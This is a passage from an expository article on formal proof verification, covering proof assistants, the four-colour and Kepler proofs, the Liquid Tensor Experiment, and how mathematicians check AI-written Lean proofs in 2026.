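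Mathematicians can even spread a mistake by reusing the argument that contains it. Bernstein's list includes a 1970 argument by Baker about functions of complex numbers. Others used it in later generalizations before Julien Duval noticed the flaw. In 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that the answer Baker had implied was wrong, so nobody can repair the argument.

Discussion works only if the people who need to know about an error hear of it. Nikolai Mnev found the mistakes in Biss's work and quietly told Biss and other experts. Granville says Mnev waited four years for a correction, then made the mistakes public because he was concerned that others were building on the work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis themselves acknowledged that mathematicians ignore most published theorems, and those never go through the process that is supposed to make theorems reliable.

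Their prediction about formal proofs has also held up poorly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certified before anyone had turned it into an argument that people could read and discuss.

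## How does a proof assistant check a proof, and why did mathematicians start using one?

A proof assistant breaks a proof into steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows one of a few fixed rules. If any step doesn't, the kernel rejects the proof. Some mathematicians started using proof assistants because referees could not finish checking a proof, and others because they no longer fully trusted their own work.

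### Statements and proofs in a formal language

The author first has to write every definition and statement in the system's formal language. In Lean and Rocq, every object has a type, such as natural number, function or group. Types rule out meaningless expressions. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that nobody can write "1 + true" in such a language, so no proof has to deal with it.

Grayson (2018), in *An Introduction to Univalent Foundations for Mathematicians*, builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number. So 2 is short for S(S(0)), and 4 is short for S(S(S(S(0)))). Lean defines addition by two rules (Grayson uses their mirror image):

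- n + 0 = n
- n + S(m) = S(n + m)

With these rules, 2 + 2 becomes S(2 + 1), then S(S(2 + 0)), then S(S(2)), which is 4. Both sides of "2 + 2 = 4" unfold to the same expression, so the proof is a single word, "refl" in Grayson's notation and "rfl" in Lean. Both are short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function f that turns any proof x of A into a proof f(x) of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type, which many programming languages do for ordinary programs.

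### A Lean proof, line by line

The next theorem is that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. This differs from the first rule for addition, which has the zero on the right. Lean cannot unfold 0 + n unless n is given as 0 or as the successor of something, so "rfl" fails here. The proof needs induction, which means proving the statement for 0 and then proving that if it holds for k, it also holds for k + 1.

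```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

1. The first line names the theorem, introduces n as a natural number and gives the statement. The proof comes after "by".
2. The second line starts the induction, which leaves two goals to prove.
3. The first goal is 0 + 0 = 0. Both sides unfold to 0, so "rfl" proves it.
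4. The second goal is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. Here "ih", the induction hypothesis, is a proof that 0 + k = k. The command "rw" rewrites the goal. It first uses a library theorem, Nat.add_assoc, to move the brackets, which gives (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. It then uses "ih" to replace 0 + k with k. The two sides are now identical, and "rw" finishes the proof by reflexivity.

Suppose the author forgets the last step and leaves out "ih". Lean then reports "unsolved goals" and displays this:

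```
k : Nat
ih : 0 + k = k
⊢ 0 + k + 1 = k + 1
```

The first two lines list what the author can use, and the line after ⊢ is what the author still has to prove. A human reader would fill in this missing step without noticing, but Lean rejects the proof without it. To come back to a step later, an author can write "sorry" in its place. Lean then accepts the file with a warning, and anyone can use Lean to check whether a theorem depends on a "sorry".

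### Tactics, the library and axioms

Commands such as "induction" and "rw" are tactics, which build pieces of a proof for the author. De Moura (2025), in *Verified Collaboration*, compares them to moves in a game whose board displays the remaining goals. Some tactics search for a proof automatically. The tactic "simp" simplifies a goal by trying many known equations, and "linarith" tries to combine known linear inequalities into the one the author wants.

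Most proofs build on earlier results. Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). An author can cite a theorem from the library instead of proving it again, but has to know its name or find it. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recorded about ten thousand searches for theorems while working on that proof.

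The library rests on a few axioms. The proof assistant HOL Light has three, which state that an infinite collection exists, that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, and that a proof may pick an object with a given property without describing how (the axiom of choice). Most of mathlib also rests on three axioms, which differ slightly from these. A Lean command lists the axioms any theorem depends on, so an author cannot easily add an extra one unnoticed.

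### Why trust can rest on a small kernel

Tactics can be long, complicated and full of bugs, but they only propose proofs. Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* describes how tactics in Coq (now Rocq) prepare candidate proofs and submit them to the kernel. If a tactic makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result, so the author loses some time but no false theorem is accepted.

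People can therefore focus their checking on the kernel. HOL Light's kernel has ten rules of inference and a few hundred lines of code. Experts have read it closely and formally verified it. In *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) call a HOL Light proof "more reliable by orders of magnitude" than one that has only passed peer review. Kernels have had bugs, but a few hundred lines are far easier to inspect than the half-million lines of proof that HOL Light checked in that project.

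Proof assistants have two main ways to make sure that the kernel checks every step. Lean and Rocq build a complete proof object. For the theorem above, this object applies the principle of induction to a proof for 0 and a function that turns a proof for k into one for k + 1. The kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. The system can also save the object so that a separate program can recheck it. De Moura lists outside checkers for Lean written in several programming languages and adds that sceptics can write their own.

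HOL Light and Isabelle use a design that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. Milner created a programming language, ML, that lets a programmer restrict which functions can create data of a given type. In these proof assistants, "theorem" is a restricted type, and only the kernel's rules can create one. For example, one rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B", or stops with an error if its inputs don't match that pattern. Users can write any program that calls these rules, but the program can't create a theorem any other way. The system therefore doesn't need to store the steps of a proof, because every theorem must have been produced by the rules.

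Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that stored proof objects waste memory. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through. He also objects that the systems with proof objects put too much into their kernels. Isabelle and HOL Light derive recursive functions from more basic principles outside the kernel, while the other systems build such features into their kernels, which leaves more room for bugs.

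A practical disadvantage of Milner's design is that a theorem cannot be used outside the session that produced it unless someone runs the proof again. Hales and colleagues ran into this in the Kepler project when they spread one calculation over many processors. They had to combine the results in a modified version of HOL Light that accepts a theorem from another session if all the definitions and axioms behind it match. Users of Milner's design can still store a proof when they want to. Hales and colleagues recorded the steps of the main proof and replayed them in another proof assistant, HOL Zero.

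### The four-colour theorem

Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by following Kempe's plan. They listed a set of arrangements, at least one of which must appear in every map, and showed that none of them can appear in the smallest map needing five colours.

To show that every map contains something on the list, they used a method called discharging. It gives each country a charge of 6 − k, where k is the number of its neighbours. By Euler's formula, the charges always add up to 12. Moving charge between countries does not change the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. Appel and Haken give a simple example for maps in which every country has at least five neighbours. Each country with exactly five gives 1/5 of a unit of charge to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours.

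- A country with five neighbours starts with 1. It gives everything away if all its neighbours have seven or more, so if it stays positive, it borders a country with five or six.
- A country with six neighbours starts with 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven neighbours starts with −1. It becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, and two of those six must border each other.
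- A country with eight or more neighbours cannot receive enough to become positive. With eight, for example, it starts with −2 and receives at most 8/5.

Every such map therefore contains a country with five neighbours that borders a country with five or six. Neither pair could be ruled out of the smallest map needing five colours, so Appel and Haken looked for larger arrangements and adjusted their discharging rules about 500 times. They analysed about 10,000 cases by hand. The final proof used 1,482 arrangements, and a computer had to show that none of them could occur in such a map. This took 1,200 hours on three computers.

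The referees checked the discharging from the authors' notes and used an independent program to check the rest. Many mathematicians were still unhappy, partly because they had hoped for a short proof that explained why the theorem is true. There were also good reasons to doubt the details. Readers found several small errors in the part done by hand, and Appel and Haken published a corrected account in 1989. As Gonthier points out, running the same program again is weak evidence, because programmers cause most computer errors. The referees' independent program was better evidence, though two programmers can misunderstand a problem in the same way.

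In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the four color theorem that used 633 arrangements and 32 discharging rules. Computer programs checked both halves of the proof. The new proof removed most of the remaining doubt, but readers still had to trust that the programs did what the proof needed.

Gonthier started in 2000 by proving that part of the 1997 code was correct, mainly to find out how fast Coq was. That worked, but it left open whether the code's specification was right. He could settle that only by formalizing the whole theorem, which he finished in 2005, with early help from Benjamin Werner.

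Coq's kernel can run programs as part of checking a proof, just as it can work out 2 + 2. Gonthier wrote a program to test an arrangement and proved that whenever the program returns "true", the arrangement cannot occur in the smallest map needing five colours. After that, each arrangement needed only two logical steps and a computation. One arrangement would have needed more than 20 million cases if written out in full. Coq took an hour to check it, and three days to check the complete proof.

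The formal proof has about 60,000 lines, but a sceptical reader needs to study only the definitions behind the final statement. Gonthier first proved a version about abstract networks, whose definitions were part of some 5,000 lines of difficult mathematics. He then also proved the theorem for maps in the ordinary plane. That version needs about 40 lines to define maps, regions and neighbours, and about 100 to describe the real numbers.

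People had worried most about the tests on the arrangements, but formalizing them took a few months of part-time work. The "obvious" geometry took years, including the fact that a flat map cut along a ring and glued back together is still flat. In his accounts, Gonthier emphasizes new mathematics more than errors. He found a new way to define which networks are flat and a simpler way to search a map for the arrangements. The simpler search replaced a method whose proof of correctness had never appeared in print.

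### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, and the *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to it.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture relied on far more code than the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) gives over 50,000 lines for Hales's calculations and 137,000 for Ferguson's, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the four-colour proof. The referees checked many individual claims and found them essentially correct, but they could not check everything and gave up after four years. The magazine Plus quotes Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, as saying "We failed" of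 the attempt to verify the proof completely. The chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, was 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct.

Hales was frustrated and wanted to bypass the referees, so in January 2003 he announced a project to formalize the proof, called Flyspeck. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Divide space into cells around the centres of the balls. This reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its close neighbours.
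2. Describe the possible arrangements of those neighbours as networks, and have a computer list every network that could belong to a counterexample. The formalized version has 18,762 of them.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to show that none of these networks can come from real balls.

The argument also needs nearly a thousand inequalities that are more complicated, which a computer proves with interval arithmetic. This method replaces each rounded number with a range that certainly contains the true value. Hales and colleagues give the example of x − arctan x for x between 1 and 2. A simple calculation gives a range from −0.11 to 1.22, which is too wide to show that the expression is positive. A better method, which also uses the expression's derivatives, proves that it is positive by giving a range from 0.108 to 0.927.

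For the formal statement, the team gave every ball a radius of 1 and counted the centres inside a large sphere of radius r. The theorem is that for every packing there is a number c such that, whenever r is at least 1,

number of centres ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

The large sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing both sides by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for balls at the edge of the sphere and approaches zero as r grows.

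The team finished in 2014. The formal proof has about half a million lines and took an estimated 20 work-years. HOL Light carries out arithmetic through its rules of inference instead of using the processor's arithmetic, so checking the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, while ordinary code had needed about ten hours. A second run at Radboud University gave identical results.

Along the way, the team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant problem was an incomplete argument in the hardest part of the original text. The proof had assumed, without fully justifying it, that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons, and the repair took up a long section of the 2009 paper. People, rather than the proof assistant, found this gap while writing a more detailed version of the proof for formalization. A mailing-list post, *Gap in the original Hales-Ferguson proof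 of Kepler*, argues that probably nobody would have noticed it without the project. The referees' 99 per cent certainty was therefore reasonable for the conjecture but too high for the proof as written.

The work also uncovered a bug in Hales's program for listing networks. The original calculation had never triggered the bug, but an early draft of the new proof missed two networks because of it.

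The formal proof does not certify the 1998 proof, because Hales rewrote so much of it. Christian Marchal's new way of dividing space replaced the original in 2007 and made the text much shorter. In the formal proof, Isabelle checked the list of networks and HOL Light checked the rest, and someone translated the statement about the list from one system to the other by hand. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

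### Univalent Foundations

Errors in his own papers had frightened Vladimir Voevodsky, and he was planning work that he thought would be too complicated for anyone to review reliably. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations* reports his view that the more original an idea is, the more checking its author has to do afterwards. He wanted computers to make that checking easier.

He began thinking about computer verification in 2002 and found that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, was awkward for this. Set theory builds everything out of sets, and there is more than one way to do so. Grayson's example is the number 3, which can be defined as {0, 1, 2} or as {2}. Mathematicians ignore such differences, but a formal proof about one version does not automatically apply to the other.

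By late 2009, Voevodsky had worked out his solution, a version of type theory with an extra principle called the univalence axiom. Roughly, the axiom makes two structures equal whenever they match in every way that matters, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. Two things can be proved equal in more than one way. Quanta Magazine's *Will Computers Redefine the Roots of Math?* gives the example of two apples and two oranges, which can be paired up in two ways, each a different proof that the two collections are equivalent. Equality then behaves like the paths between points, and the deformations between paths, in Voevodsky's mistaken 1991 theorem with Kapranov.

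According to Grayson, Voevodsky spent three months writing the first proofs in Coq, and they later became part of a shared library called UniMath. In 2012–13 more than thirty mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists spent a year on the subject at the Institute for Advanced Study.

The project had no single theorem to finish, so it has no labour total to compare with Hales's 20 work-years. It also didn't catch a famous error. Voevodsky hoped to formalize his proof of the Milnor conjecture, which had won him the Fields Medal, but he died in 2017. The following year, Grayson suggested formalizing Voevodsky's work in that area as a memorial. The project had produced a language for checking future mathematics, but by then nobody had used it to check the body of work in which Voevodsky had made one of his mistakes.

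### Was it worth the effort?

Most mathematicians did not follow these examples. Michael Harris told Quanta Magazine that the drive to mechanize proof "doesn't strongly motivate most mathematicians". One reason was the amount of work involved. Formalizing the Kepler proof took 20 work-years and confirmed a statement that nearly everyone already believed. The text of the proof is about 300 pages long, so the work averaged about three and a half weeks per page, including the time spent verifying the programs, while a referee typically spends minutes on a page.

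Another objection is that a proof should help people understand why a theorem is true, which half a million lines of code will not do for most readers. That is fair as a description of the code, but writing it forced Gonthier and Hales to understand their proofs better. Gonthier found new mathematics, and Hales ended up with a clearer proof, divided into largely independent parts. The Kepler project also led John Harrison to build large libraries of geometry and analysis for HOL Light, which others can use. The project was less useful to others than it could have been, because the team proved most of its own lemmas only in the narrow form it needed.

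In 2014, the objection that formal proof took too much work was hard to answer for a typical paper. Twenty work-years made sense for a famous theorem whose referees had given up, but not for a result that a specialist could check in a week. Grayson predicted in 2018 that mathematicians would adopt formal proof once they felt more successful with it than without it, and that this would require better tools and a large library. The library has since grown, and AI now does much of the work. According to Hales, the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 has 13 million lines, which AI wrote in 11 days.

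## What did the Liquid Tensor Experiment check, and what did it find?

The Liquid Tensor Experiment used Lean to check a new theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. The theorem was true, and its proof needed only small corrections. Scholze, who had disputed Mochizuki's proof two years earlier, asked for the check because he had doubts about his own proof and thought nobody else had read it closely. Hales, by contrast, had turned to a proof assistant because his referees gave up.

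### What the theorem says

Clausen and Scholze want to replace topological spaces, the usual setting for limits and continuity, with objects they call condensed sets. They build these from profinite sets, which come from an endless series of finite choices. The set of all infinite strings of digits is one example. Scholze points out in *Liquid tensor experiment* that schools already teach the number line this way. Every number from 0 to 1 is a string of digits after a decimal point, as long as you treat 0.0999… and 0.1000… as the same number.

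Their reason is that topological spaces combine badly with algebra. For example, the real numbers can have their usual notion of nearness, or every number can be isolated from all the others. The map from the second group to the first that sends each number to itself pairs every element of one with exactly one element of the other. In algebra that normally means two groups are the same, but these two have different notions of nearness. Among condensed groups, the difference between them is itself a group, so algebra can take account of it.

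Analysis also needs a notion of completeness, which here means roughly that a space contains all the weighted sums it should. Suppose you assign a vector in a space V to each point of a profinite set S. A measure on S distributes weight over S, and the weighted sum of the vectors should also be in V. Clausen and Scholze call V "p-liquid", for p at most 1, if for each q below p, this sum exists in V and is uniquely determined for every measure whose weights w have a bounded total of |w|^q. They first tried ordinary measures, with q = 1, but two spaces that meet this condition can combine into one that doesn't.

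The theorem concerns the space M of these measures on S and a p-Banach space V, which is a complete space in which multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its size by |a|^p. It says that

Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

The first of these groups, Ext¹(M, V), describes the ways to build a larger group that contains V and becomes M when you collapse V to zero. If both groups have two elements, the larger group can be either pairs of bits or the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 with addition modulo 4, where 0 and 2 form the smaller group. The theorem implies that taking pairs is the only way to combine M and V. The higher Ext groups measure less direct obstacles of the same kind.

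If the theorem is true, liquid spaces stay liquid under all the standard constructions, and much of analysis can be done as algebra. Clausen had sketched how to prove basic facts about compact complex manifolds this way, with all the estimates confined to the proof of this one theorem. If it is false, condensed sets do not work for the real numbers, and the case for replacing topological spaces with them fails.

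### Why Scholze had doubts

Scholze worked out the proof in his head during one week in July 2019. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, he finished it that Friday while hungover, because he did not think he could rebuild the argument after a weekend away from it. He wrote it down that November.

Peter Scholze posted his challenge on 5 December 2020 on the Xena blog, run by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. He wrote that for a theorem this basic "being 99.9% sure is not enough". Study groups around the world were reading his lecture notes on condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake might never be found. He also knew he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had twice received full marks for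 a wrong solution in the selection exams for the mathematical olympiad, and some leading mathematicians had once approved his proof of another conjecture before a fatal mistake was found.

Voevodsky thought errors could go undetected under similar conditions, when a trusted author makes an argument that is hard to check. In this case, though, the author pointed out those conditions himself.

### Theorem 9.4

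The proof has to deal with two difficulties. The real numbers are not built from finite choices in the way that condensed sets are, and bounds on real numbers do not survive addition, since two numbers of size 1 can add up to 2. The proof therefore has to keep track of sizes at every step. In outline it goes as follows:

1. Replace real numbers with series in a variable T that have whole-number coefficients. For example, 3 + T + 4T² gives 3.14 when T is 1/10. Different series can give the same number, as 1 and 10T do, but every such coincidence comes from multiples of 10T − 1. Once you put a bound on each coefficient, it has only finitely many possible values, so the series form a profinite set.
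2. Replace the resulting space of measures with a chain of simpler groups, in which a map d leads from each group to the next and applying d twice always gives zero.
3. Show that whatever d sends to zero came from the previous group in the chain. The Ext groups are then zero.

Theorem 9.4 in Scholze's lecture notes does the hard part of the third step, with explicit control of sizes. In the form that the Lean project used, it says roughly that for every x in the first m groups there is a y in the previous group with

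‖x − d(y)‖ ≤ K·‖d(x)‖ + ε,

where ε is a margin as small as you like. If d(x) is zero, then x is almost exactly d(y). The constant K, and two others that set the bounds on the groups themselves, depend on m but not on S or V. One choice therefore works for every finite set S, and so for the profinite sets that finite sets build up.

Scholze proved this by induction from a more complicated statement that involves choosing a series of constants, each of which may depend only on the ones before it. He thought this might be "the most logically involved statement I have ever proved". Choosing two constants in the wrong order would ruin the proof, and a reader could easily miss the mistake.

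### How the contributors divided the work

Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, led the project. He had been afraid that he would spend a year or two on the check and then hear that everyone already believed the theorem because Scholze had proved it. So he asked Scholze to say publicly why the check mattered, and Scholze wrote the blog post.

Commelin started with the statement of Theorem 9.4, since that was the part Scholze was unsure of. On 20 January 2021, he announced in *liquid tensor experiment*, a discussion on the Lean community's message board, that he, Adam Topaz and Buzzard had formalized the statement, and he invited others to help with the proof (Commelin, 2021).

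The team wrote a blueprint, a detailed version of the proof for human readers, with links from its definitions and lemmas to the corresponding Lean code. Software by Patrick Massot used the blueprint to draw a dependency graph, showing the results each lemma needs and whether they have been formally proved yet. Commelin posted self-contained pieces of the proof on the message board, and people picked the ones they knew how to do. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on Gordan's lemma, a standard result about whole-number solutions of linear inequalities.

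Contributors could work in any order because Lean lets them write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, use the example of proving that condensed groups form an "abelian category", which lets mathematicians use a large body of standard algebra. Once someone had stated this with a "sorry", everyone else could use it straight away. Another contributor could then split the missing proof into smaller statements, each with its own "sorry", until every piece was easy enough to prove. Commelin and Topaz call the unproved statements mathematical debt. When an informal proof postpones a justification, the reader has to check that the author later supplies it and that the reasoning is not circular, but Lean keeps track of both.

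Commelin completed the formal proof of Theorem 9.4 on 29 May 2021, less than six months after the challenge. The rest of the project took just over another year. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) gives 14 July 2022 as the end date and credits 19 people with the mathematics, including Scholze.

The length of the written proof did not reflect how much work it took to formalize. Buzzard (2025) recalls that the proof of the core was about eight pages long and concerned objects an undergraduate could understand. In Scholze's notes, the full theorem followed from the core in fewer than ten lines, but those lines took over a year to formalize. They relied on standard theory that Lean's library did not yet have, including a general definition of Ext.

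### What the check found

Scholze posted a progress report on the Xena blog on 5 June 2021, a week after the core was finished. *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a talk about the project (Commelin, 2023), quotes much of it. Scholze judged the proof correct "up to some usual slight imprecisions", but two of these had worried him.

The first slip concerned the sizes of vectors after part of a space is collapsed to zero. This turns many old vectors into a single new one, whose size is the greatest lower bound of the old sizes. There may be no old vector of exactly that size, just as there is no smallest positive number, so it isn't always possible to pick one. Scholze wrote that he was "sweating a little bit" over this one day, but very minor changes to the argument fixed the problem.

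The second slip was in one of the assumptions of Lemma 9.6, with some related imprecision around an earlier proposition. Scholze corrected it quickly but still took it seriously, because the proof had little margin for error and might have failed if a constant had needed to be very different from the one he had claimed.

Both slips could be fixed, and Scholze said they were the kind of oversight he had wanted the check to catch. The contributors also changed the statements of some lemmas and answered a question his lecture notes had left open.

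The project also simplified the proof. To replace a group A with a chain of simpler groups, Scholze had used a construction called a Breen–Deligne resolution. It starts with a formal symbol [a] for each element a, then adds a second group to impose the rule [a + b] = [a] + [b], a third to handle the relations among those rules, and so on. The proof that such resolutions exist relies on homotopy theory, which nobody had formalized. While listing the properties the proof needed, Commelin found that an easier construction had them too. The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a report written between the two milestones, identifies it as a known construction of Saunders Mac Lane's. Mac Lane's construction is not a full substitute for a resolution, so the team also needed a new lemma: if all the Ext groups vanish for his chain, they vanish for A.

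Scholze also learned why his proof worked. When he posted the challenge, he did not understand why he had to leave the real numbers and work with series. The contributors had to formalize a lot of convex geometry for Gordan's lemma, which made him see that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

When p = 1/2, for example, the size of a vector (x, y) is √|x| + √|y|. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) have size 1, but the point halfway between them, (1/2, 1/2), has size about 1.41. The vectors of size at most 1 therefore do not form a convex shape, so the usual methods for convex shapes do not apply.

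### The one-mind barrier

Scholze said that while looking for the proof he could not keep all its objects in his "RAM", and he expected readers to have the same trouble. In the 2022 talk *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, Commelin presents the project as a way past this limit. When a proof has to fit in one person's head, its author can barely manage it and a referee may not manage it at all. Lean keeps track of side conditions, changes to definitions and whether a lemma proves exactly what a later step needs, though it does not make the mathematics simpler. A contributor can therefore concentrate on one lemma and then forget how its proof went.

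Commelin's experience supports this. His attempts to understand the proof on paper "all failed dramatically", but he understood it better as the formalization went on. Scholze wrote in his progress report that, besides its authors, the computer and Commelin now understood the proof.

Scholze, who understood the proof, was always available to explain it, and Commelin chose the pieces for others to work on. People can divide up the work of formalizing a proof only if someone can identify the pieces. Members of Project LANA, who are trying to check Mochizuki's theory in Lean, still could not see how its disputed corollary follows. The Liquid Tensor Experiment shows that many people can check a proof that few of them understand, provided that someone can answer their questions. It provides much less evidence about proofs whose authors cannot explain them to others.

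### What the check did not show

The final Lean statement is only a few lines long and looks much like the theorem in Scholze's post. But it depends on more than a thousand definitions, and a mistake in one of them could have made the theorem true for an uninteresting reason. In the extreme case, defining every Ext group to be zero would have made the theorem trivial. Commelin thought checking all the definitions by hand was unrealistic.

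The team added a folder of examples to show that the main definitions behave as they should. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* goes through them. One example shows that Lean's real numbers have the properties that single out the real numbers. Another shows that Ext¹ for the integers modulo n has n elements. For n = 2, this matches the two ways of combining two groups of two elements into a group of four. The calculation rules out a definition of Ext that always gives zero, but examples cannot rule out every subtle mistake.

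Commelin and Topaz argue that this is still a big improvement, because a reader needs to trust only the definitions, not the whole proof. Scholze was less sure that it helped here. After the project ended, he said it was easier for a person to see that the proof contained enough ideas to work than to be certain that all the definitions were right. The first half of the project had "radically changed" his confidence, because he could watch the contributors follow his manuscript line by line and catch his slips. The second half didn't add to his confidence, though he joked that he had already been 100 per cent sure. The Lean proof of Theorem 9.4 was convincing partly because the theorem concerns fairly simple objects, which made it easier to tell what Lean had checked.

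Lean also did not check all of the new theory. Scholze's challenge covered the vanishing of the Ext groups, and the step from there to the good behaviour of liquid spaces was an informal argument that he called "very safe". The formal proof did not follow the original exactly as written, because it used Mac Lane's construction.

### A faulty lemma from 1965

The slips in Scholze's proof were in recent lecture notes, and he could fix them within days. Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found a much older mistake while formalizing the theory of divided powers. Buzzard had suggested this work as a step towards a human-led formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. That project began before AI produced the formal proof of the theorem announced in 2026.

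Divided powers are substitutes for xⁿ/n! in number systems where you cannot divide by n!. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025) explain in *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* that algebraic geometers needed them because integrating a polynomial introduces fractions, as when Tⁿ becomes Tⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck suggested working in a system that already contains all the terms Tⁿ/n!. Pierre Berthelot used this idea to develop crystalline cohomology, a way of studying polynomial equations that was later used in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

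In the simplest case, one introduces a symbol T⁽ⁿ⁾ to stand for Tⁿ/n! and multiplies these symbols by a fixed rule. For example, T⁽²⁾ × T⁽³⁾ = 10 T⁽⁵⁾, because (T²/2)(T³/6) = T⁵/12, which is 10 times T⁵/120. A module is like a vector space, but its coefficients come from a number system R that may not allow division. The same construction gives an algebra Γ_R(M) for any module M. In 1965 Norbert Roby published a proof that this algebra has divided powers of its own, but one of the lemmas contained a mistake.

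The mistake was about what happens when R is replaced by another system S. *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (2025), by the same two mathematicians, gives both versions, where ⊗ stands for extending the coefficients from R to S:

- Roby's lemma used S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(M).
- The correct statement is S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M).

The first version does not extend M as well. It fails, for example, when R is the real numbers and S and M are both the complex numbers. The degree-one part of Γ_R(M) is M, which has two dimensions over the real numbers, so extending the coefficients gives a space with two dimensions over the complex numbers. But the degree-one part of Γ_S(M) is also M, which has only one dimension over the complex numbers, so the two sides cannot match.

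Roby had proved the correct version himself in 1963 and then misquoted it. The error may have lasted so long because most people who use these algebras treat them as black boxes. The full details of the constructions run to more than 100 pages.

The theorem was true, so the error could be repaired. Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched a proof in 1978 that avoids the mistake, and Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández used the same idea. They start with a system in which division by n! is possible, show that the divided powers there restrict to a smaller system without division, and carry them over to the general case. In December 2025, their Lean version still took another of Roby's theorems as an axiom because they had not finished formalizing its proof.

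## What can still be wrong when a proof assistant accepts a proof?

A proof assistant can accept a proof of the wrong statement, and in rare cases a bug makes it accept an invalid proof. Both risks were more acceptable when people wrote formal proofs by hand, because they understood what they were writing and were not trying to trick the checker. AI systems now write formal proofs that nobody will read in full, so mathematicians have had to decide which checks can replace reading.

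### Proofs too long to read

Autoformalization, in which an AI system does the formalizing, advanced very quickly in 2026. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard recalls that formalizing global class field theory, a difficult part of number theory, "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025. On 26 June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that the company's model Sol had formalized a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, with no assumptions beyond the usual axioms. Buzzard found proofs of hard theorems from class field theory among the 1.2 million lines Sol had written in three weeks.

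Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher, such as which theorem to finish soon. The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that shows each agent what to prove next by keeping a graph of theorem statements, much like the dependency graph for the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 450 days to read it.

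On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers with new results, many of them with Lean code. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, Benjamin Friedman reports in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). By early November, Axiom Math had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

Some people took the Lean code as a guarantee that OpenAI's results were right, and others thought that Lean code from an AI showed very little. In a post on the Xena blog on 12 November, Buzzard took a position between these two and set out four questions to ask about any Lean project, especially one that an AI wrote:

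1. Is the formal statement really the theorem that the author claims?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can answer the last three. The first needs someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics.

### Is the statement right?

Buzzard's example is this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

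```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, so the statement also needs the conditions a > 0, b > 0 and c > 0.

This particular mistake would soon come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean without exploiting a bug. An AI could easily prove that the statement is false, and a careless reader might mistake that for a refutation of Fermat's theorem. A misstatement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the formal version included the three missing conditions and also an unwanted one, n ≥ c. It would still look like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it has a four-line proof:

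1. Suppose that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and name the numbers so that b is at least as large as a.
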